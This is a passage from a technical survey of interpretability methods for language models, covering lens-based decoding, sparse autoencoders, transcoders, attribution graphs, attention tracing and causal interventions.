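The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent a word in roughly the same direction as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that this condition often fails. In two of the models tested, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input word. The lens also favoured some words whatever the prompt. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

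Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by adding a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. This partly answers Hewitt and Liang's objection, because the lens has no outside labels from which to learn information that isn't in the model. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

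The same training makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding hidden steps. The final prediction on the spider prompt is "8", so a tuned lens would lose accuracy by showing "spider" at any layer. If an early layer contains signs that the answer will be a small number, the lens does best by showing the most likely small number from then on. Gurnee and colleagues observed this on a prompt whose hidden concept is Mars and whose answer is "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, and Mars appeared in some layers but ranked lower. They also found that in the earliest layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

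### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Like the tuned lens, it puts a matrix between a middle layer and the output. They get the matrix by measuring how the model responds to small changes, not by training the matrix to match the final answer.

If an experimenter changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, the change passes through the later layers and shifts the final vectors at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this shift to a first approximation. Gurnee and colleagues average it over starting positions, over all the positions that follow, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data:

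$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{t' \geq t}$$

The angle brackets stand for this average, and $L$ is the last layer.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and continue as with the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be exactly the logit lens. The researchers measured the shift at the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

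Averaging is needed because a concept's effect depends on the prompt. When the question is how many legs the animal has, strengthening a spider direction makes "8" more probable. A Jacobian from this prompt alone would therefore mix the concept of a spider with how the model is using it. Averaging over a thousand prompts, most of which have nothing to do with counting legs, leaves the spider direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider". Averaging over later positions also matters, since a model may represent a concept well before naming it. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, and adding more improved it modestly.

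Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" to the spider prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-lens readings at its middle layers. In the Mars example, the top J-lens reading changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers got deeper. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known hidden concept, counting how often the concept ranked among each lens's top words at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, though it was only a little better than the logit lens on multi-hop questions. It was much better on others, such as rhyming verse and questions in several languages. The tuned lens came last. When the task was to predict the model's next word, the tuned lens was best and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. Deleting J-lens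 directions for hidden concepts also disturbed the output of multi-hop prompts about twice as much as deleting logit-lens directions. This suggests that Yang and colleagues may have underestimated the second hop by moving activations in a direction the model uses less.

### The J-space and what the lens misses

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that belongs to one token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call these J-lens vectors, written $v_i$ below. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can produce practically any activation. The description becomes informative only if a few of them are enough. The J-space of a layer is therefore the set of points that one can make by adding together at most $k$ J-lens vectors, none with a negative weight:

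$$\mathcal{J}_\ell = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; |S| \leq k,\; a_i \geq 0 \Big\}$$

The choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues usually set it no higher than 25, roughly the number of J-lens vectors that were more active than random directions in the middle layers. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it, and this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. For their probes of hidden concepts, the share was still only about 10 to 15%. A list of J-lens words therefore captures only a small part of what the network represents.

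The lens misses some concepts because it has one vector per token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens can't appear whole. The hidden concept "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. "Preeclampsia" would probably also appear in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that would naturally end in it, averaged the activations at that point, and adjusted for how activations vary in general. With this lens, "photosynthesis" could appear as a whole word. But the lens is built from activations at points where the model is about to output the word, so it shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

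In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readings are noisy and mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words, or has formed them in a way that the average Jacobian fails to capture so far from the output. They also couldn't interpret some readings at later layers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts relate, so a prompt about a spider with eight legs could give the same words as one about eight spiders.

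### Patchscopes

Researchers can get more than single words from an activation by having a language model describe it in ordinary text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for this. The method runs a model on the prompt of interest and saves one vector. It then runs a model on a second prompt, written to bring out the desired information, and at a chosen layer replaces the vector of a placeholder word with the saved one. The second run then continues and generates text. The two runs may use different models, in which case a learned function can convert the vector from one to the other.

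For the spider, the second prompt might list a few things with short descriptions and end in the placeholder "x", so the model has to describe whatever the inserted vector represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such a prompt to follow how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". Vectors taken at the last word, "Wales", from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 the model described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. The vector had gradually incorporated information from the earlier words in the name.

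They also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. However, the design of the comparison favoured Patchscopes. A Patchscope counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of text for at least one choice of layer in the second run, while the probe had a single guess. Several probes also had fewer than 40 training examples.

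A more serious difficulty is that the second run processes the vector further. If a researcher inserts the spider vector into "The number of legs on x is" and gets "8", the model may have looked up the number during the second run. Using a prompt that elicits only the name is safer but still not conclusive, because later layers might turn a vector that contains just "spins webs" into "spider". At least the second run has no access to the rest of the original prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that information can be decoded from the vector with the help of the later computation, not that the vector contains all of it.

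That extra computation can help a model answer two-hop questions. Vicuna correctly answered 9 of 46 such questions for which it could supply both facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". This produced the right answer for 23 of the 46, counting a question as correct if any combination of layers worked. For some of the questions Vicuna had got wrong, the vector evidently contained enough information about the company to produce the chief executive's name.

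### Hidden numbers in rows of dots

Filler tokens are a hard test for these methods because the text at those positions doesn't show what the model is computing. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with filler consisting of rows of dots or counting numbers between the question and the answer. On questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80), the filler raised accuracy from 21% to 24% in DeepSeek and from 27% to 36% in Kimi. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

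Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at each dot and looked at which number scored highest. The first fact was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model seems to have recalled the facts but failed to add them. A J-lens gave nearly the same results, with the strongest signal for each number at the same layer and position.

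Brauer and colleagues built a procedure to recover hidden values without knowing them in advance. It applies the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers, subtracts each token's average score over all questions, adds up the results, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A separate language model, the judge, is given neither the question nor the answer and guesses what the first model was computing. On questions the models had answered correctly, the hidden values were among the judge's top two guesses 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. Without the judge, they were among the top two tokens 35% to 85% of the time.

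The judge brings back the problem that Hewitt and Liang raised, because it can itself supply the fact that tungsten has atomic number 74. Brauer and colleagues checked for this on DeepSeek's two-fact questions, where the best judge found both numbers 82% of the time. When they removed every token that wasn't a number, including the names of elements, its score fell to 36%, about what the token list gave without a judge. When they kept the names but replaced the correct numbers with random ones, it still scored 39%. They conclude that the judge chooses among candidates already in the list, but a score of 39% without the correct numbers suggests that it also works some of them out from the names. The equations give cleaner evidence because their variables are meaningless letters, which don't help the judge. The hidden value in them was among the top two numbers in 82% of DeepSeek's cases, with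 or without a judge.

One two-hop task asked for the last letter of an Indian state capital's name, or for a letter in a chemical element's name. The unstated name was among the top two words, in English or Chinese, in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi. This task resembles the spider prompt more than adding two atomic numbers does, because the model can look up those numbers separately.

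Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the content at the dots affects the answer. They paired questions that required adding the same number but recalling different facts. As the model processed the second question, they replaced what later positions read from the dots with the corresponding content from the first question. With 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93% of the effect on the answer's rank, and copying the other 41 had little effect.

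Every hidden value in these tasks was a number or a short name, and Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to such cases. An intention to deceive might show up only through related words. The logit lens cannot detect information in directions that correspond to no word, and Brauer and colleagues point out that a J-lens would not help. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction because they learn their directions from the activations, without using a vocabulary.

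## How sparse features and attribution graphs are built

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that rewrites each of the language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions it has learned. Transcoders apply the same idea to the computation inside an MLP layer. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model got from one prompt to its answer.

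### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the pattern it responds to, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function $f$ outputs no negative values, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The list $z$ is often at least 32 times longer than $h$, which gives about 131,000 or more features per autoencoder for a model with 4,096 numbers at each position.

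Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss as small as possible. A typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \tilde{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the decoder's output differs from the original vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, so training favours features that are off for most inputs. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some designs omit the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

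This loss does not reward features for being meaningful. Researchers hope they will be because of superposition, the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of a few concept directions out of a very large number. If so, those directions should be an efficient way to rebuild the activation. Many features do respond to something a person can recognise, though critics dispute how much this proves.

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Suppose one autoencoder finds a "spider" feature in a middle layer and another finds an "8" feature near the output. The MLP layers between them are nonlinear, so the effect of "spider" on "8" depends on everything else that is active. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimates such effects from gradients and uses them to connect features into graphs. Hanna and colleagues describe these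 estimates as fast but of lower quality.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and is trained to predict the vector that comes out. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons. The features contain the nonlinear part of the layer, so researchers don't have to trace effects through it.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output $y^{\ell}$, then

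$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero for values below a threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it adds to. The imitation of layer 10 is therefore a sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 10.

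The training loss again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term, both summed over the layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so this penalty is close to a count of active features. Once a feature is clearly on, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

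Letting features reach later layers helps because models repeat much the same feature across layers. The numbers in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a concept for it to stay detectable in later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. For an analogy of this kind, the average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

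The shorter cross-layer graph can also hide part of the model's computation. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. The omission matters for studying hops, because researchers also want to know at what depth one concept gives rise to another.

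Cross-layer transcoders also need more decoder parameters, roughly nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. With 10 million features, the replacement for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, matched on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts that 18L got wrong or completed with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the result. Errors build up in the replacement model because each layer's errors distort the input to later layers.

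A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain much about the original. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects the errors on that prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's version:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

They add this difference back at every layer and position as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where its content came from.

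They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gave each token) and the numbers the model divides vectors by to rescale them, keeping both at their values from the original run. With these changes, the local replacement model's activations and output exactly match the original model's.

This agreement is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Even if the transcoder had random weights, the two models would agree just as well, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Judging a graph fairly therefore requires checking how much of the computation the error nodes account for, and whether the two models still agree after someone changes their activations.

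### Why direct effects are linear

An active feature adds its decoder vectors, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The stream carries this contribution forward unchanged. An attention head may copy it to a later position, but with a frozen attention pattern, the head only multiplies it by a fixed matrix. Rescaling by a frozen divisor is also a fixed multiplication. Any effect through the MLP layers in between counts as indirect, because the features in those layers are separate nodes. The target feature then takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the contribution that arrives.

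Every one of these steps is linear, so doubling the source's activation doubles its direct effect on the target, whatever other features are doing. The direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

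The sum runs over the layers at which $s$ writes to the residual stream before $t$ reads it. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how the frozen network carries a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$, including every route through attention heads and along the residual stream. This matrix is specific to a single prompt, unlike the average Jacobian of the J-lens.

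The effects on a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so the graph divides each feature's activity exactly among its sources. Besides features and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for likely next tokens. For each target node, one backward pass through the frozen network gives the effects of all earlier nodes on it.

Attribution graphs have no nodes for inactive features, although their inactivity may matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. In a medical case, the graph would likewise omit a rival diagnosis that the model had fully suppressed, unless a researcher added it.

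### A small graph with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model has to finish "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and only three features matter. Two of them, "spins webs" and "number of legs", respond to the prompt, each with an activation of 2. The third, "spider", is an intermediate feature. The output is the score of the token "8".

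| Source and target | Activation of source | Weight | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spins webs" to "spider" | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "number of legs" to "spider" | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "spider" to "8" | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| "spins webs" to "8" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "number of legs" to "8" | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The "spider" feature receives 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2, which is also its activation if it is above the feature's threshold. The token "8" receives 1.6 + 0.4 + 2.0 = 4.0.

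Multiplying along a path gives its contribution to the score. "Spins webs" gives "spider" 3.0, and half of that reaches "8", so the path through "spider" contributes 1.5, or 37.5% of the score. The direct path from "spins webs" to "8" contributes 0.4, or 10%. "Number of legs" contributes 2.0 directly (50%) and 0.1 through "spider" (2.5%). In this imaginary model, "spins webs" contributes to "8" mostly through "spider", with a smaller direct effect.

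A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They ignore plus and minus signs and convert each direct effect into a share of everything its target receives. Here the shares going into "8" are 0.5 from "number of legs", 0.4 from "spider" and 0.1 from "spins webs". If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other node along paths of any length is

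$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The pruning program first drops the nodes with the least influence on the output, keeping those that together account for about 80% of it. Then it scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence on the output. The example is too small for the first step, which would delete "spider", but the edges show how the second one works:

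| Edge | Score | Running total as share of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| "number of legs" to "8" | 0.500 | 36% |
| "spider" to "8" | 0.400 | 64% |
| "spins webs" to "spider" | 0.375 | 91% |
| "spins webs" to "8" | 0.100 | 98.2% |
| "number of legs" to "spider" | 0.025 | 100% |

At Ameisen and colleagues' usual setting of 98%, pruning removes only the last edge. At 90%, it also removes the shortcut from "spins webs" to "8", which contributed a tenth of the score. Someone reading the pruned graph would conclude that "spins webs" affects the answer only through "spider". A missing shortcut in a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

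Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. With these thresholds, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. They compared several node thresholds on one prompt, which required 18L to complete an acronym. Completeness here is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for.

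| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (usual) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Labels and supernodes

Training produces each feature as a numbered entry with no label, so someone has to work out what it represents. Researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text and gather the passages where the feature is most active, along with some where it is weaker. They also look at which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely, then write a short label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but found human ones more reliable.

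Features are easiest to label in the early layers, where many respond to a single word, and in the late layers, where many promote a single word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and would include intermediate concepts such as a diagnosis. Researchers label these partly by looking at which other features they connect to in the graph. This can make the reasoning circular. If someone labels a feature "spider" because it links webs to "8", that feature is not independent evidence that the model's reasoning included a spider step.

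Arithmetic is a good test of feature labels because researchers can check a feature on every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature labelled "preeclampsia" this way because they can't list every relevant case.

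Features are often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders produced even more specific features. Researchers therefore group features by hand into supernodes. For example, 18L completes the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. Researchers group the three into one supernode because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

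The right grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim a researcher wants to make. In a graph about Michael Jordan, for example, Ameisen and colleagues included in the Jordan group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another automatic method, meant to reduce the manual work.

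Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge. Their simplified diagrams omit parts they consider necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem", and they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. The completeness figures above apply to the pruned graphs, so a diagram with half a dozen boxes explains less than those figures indicate.

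### How good the replacement is

The largest transcoders for the two models compare as follows. Reconstruction error is the average error in imitating the MLP outputs, relative to the size of those outputs.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as 18L's and uses more of them at once, yet its error is nearly twice as large. Lindsey and colleagues gave the Dallas and preeclampsia prompts to Haiku, so the 50% agreement measured on 18L does not apply to the graphs for those prompts.

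Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness measures this one step at a time, as in the pruning table. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node. For a representative prompt on 18L, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

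The completeness scores are almost the same, so the gap in the replacement scores probably comes from path length. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, a two-step path is 64% traceable (0.8 × 0.8) and a four-step path only 41%. Multi-hop questions are harder to trace for the same reason, because longer chains of reasoning have more steps where a path can end in an error node.

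Unusual text can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.

### Open tools for open models

Outside researchers could not check these graphs at first because they cannot inspect Claude's activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for drawing such graphs on models with public weights. Anyone can also use it without writing code through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the software, tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It can run the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a single graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory. Hanna and colleagues used it to graph the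 Dallas prompt on this model and again found Texas features.

For most larger models, however, only per-layer transcoders are available, because cross-layer ones take a lot of computing resources to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library meant to make that training practical. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Both are higher than the figures for 18L, but they come from smaller transcoders on different models and prompts.

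*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text. It uses per-layer transcoders and the same formula for direct effects, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

### Tracing attention

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graphs have a large gap. They show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended to the first one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the prompt, but not how the model picked 1945.

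Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the score from which a head computes its attention. The score depends on the vector $x_q$ at the current position, the vector $x_k$ at the position it might attend to, and a fixed matrix:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A pair with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ contributes $a_i a_j\, v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j$. Other terms account for constants and reconstruction errors. In the multiple-choice case, the largest contributions came from "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. When Kamath and colleagues weakened those features and added them to another option, the model's answer changed.

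A model may not use the intermediate concept that researchers expect. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. It seems to check the stated colour directly, without first working out "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended strongly when the stated colour fitted a banana, and others when it did not. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads flipped the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

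With this method, two features several layers apart can interact through an enormous number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge now spans one layer, but it passes through an ordinary MLP, so effects are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The scores also do not fully explain attention, because softmax weights each position relative to the others, and a head may attend to one token simply because the others scored low.

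*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among interpretable components and measures how much they leave unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining what individual attention heads do across many texts. Neuronpedia now offers graphs with attention tracing from the research group OpenMOSS.

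### Circuits without transcoders

Some researchers study the original model directly instead of building an imitation of it. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a small part of the network that is enough to answer one prompt. Their nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and an edge carries one node's output to a later node. They corrupt the prompt by removing its key clue, then estimate how much the answer would change if a given edge carried its value from the corrupted run. They keep the edges with the largest estimated effects.

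To score a circuit, they compare how far it departs from the model with how far the corrupted question does. If $L$ measures the preference for the correct answer, $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $q$ the question and $q'$ its corrupted version, then

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it is at least as far off as the corrupted run. An older measure gave one circuit a score above 2 because the circuit favoured the correct answer more strongly than the model did. The new measure counts that as a failure, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour.

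The standard search worked badly on single questions, but it sometimes found a good circuit when Wu and Barez reworded the question, so they generated several candidate circuits and kept the best. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on average. That is still a lot to read, since 1.3% of the 386,713 edges in Llama 3.2 1B, one of their models, would be about 5,000.

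Wu and Barez illustrate the method with a medical question about a man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, whose legs hurt when he puts weight on them. The model assigns a probability of 0.81 to its answer, a bone disorder of the hip, and the circuit assigns it 0.56. The circuit identifies the heads and layers that carry the answer only by number, such as "layer 6, head 12", so a researcher would still need a probe, a lens or a sparse autoencoder to learn whether any of them represents a diagnosis. Wu and Barez therefore describe their circuits as a complement to transcoder graphs, which give finer detail but depend on how well the transcoder imitates the model.

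## Testing whether the intermediate concept carries the answer

A lens may decode "spider" from the activations at the word "webs" even if the model never uses that representation to produce the answer "8". To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations during a forward pass and observe how the answer changes. They call such a change an intervention. If the prompt affects the answer through the model's representation of a spider, that representation mediates the effect.

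### Causal mediation

Let $x$ be the Dallas prompt and $x'$ the same prompt with Oakland, a city in California, instead of Dallas. Let $m(x)$ be the model's representation of the state on prompt $x$. Let $Y(x, m)$ be how strongly the model prefers "Sacramento" to "Austin" when it reads prompt $x$ but an experimenter has set its state representation to $m$. Changing the city can then have three kinds of effect:

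$$\text{total} = Y(x', m(x')) - Y(x, m(x))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(x, m(x')) - Y(x, m(x))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(x', m(x)) - Y(x, m(x))$$

The total effect is the change in the model's answer when the prompt says "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves "Dallas" in the prompt and changes only the model's internal representation of the state, from Texas to California. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the city in the prompt but holds that representation at Texas, so any shift towards Sacramento has to come from a route that skips the state.

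If a model answers only through the state, the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero. If it has instead memorised which capital goes with which city, the direct effect equals the total effect and the indirect effect is zero. A model can also use both routes, in which case the two effects may not add up to the total effect because the network isn't linear.

Real interventions can't set $m$ as cleanly as these formulas assume. A model may represent Texas at several layers and token positions, and any set of features or lens vectors captures only part of that. An intervention therefore changes some of the model's representation of Texas and probably a little of something else too.

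### Suppressing, adding and swapping

Suppressing a representation tests whether the model's answer depends on it. An experimenter removes the representation of Texas from the activations, or pushes it below zero, and checks whether the model still answers "Austin". A changed answer may mean that the model needed the representation, or that the intervention damaged something else. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the representation, or another route may have made up for its loss.

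Adding a representation tests whether the rest of the network responds to it. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model processed the user's message. The model reported detecting lightning, and first used the word at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. Later layers can evidently use this vector, but the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on it when nobody has added it.

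Swapping combines the two, by taking out Texas and putting in California. It is the most informative of the three because it makes a specific prediction. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento". The argument from a successful swap goes as follows:

1. The model represents Texas when it processes the unmodified prompt.
2. Changing Texas to California, and nothing else, changes the answer to the capital of California.
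3. Therefore, the model's original answer ran through Texas.

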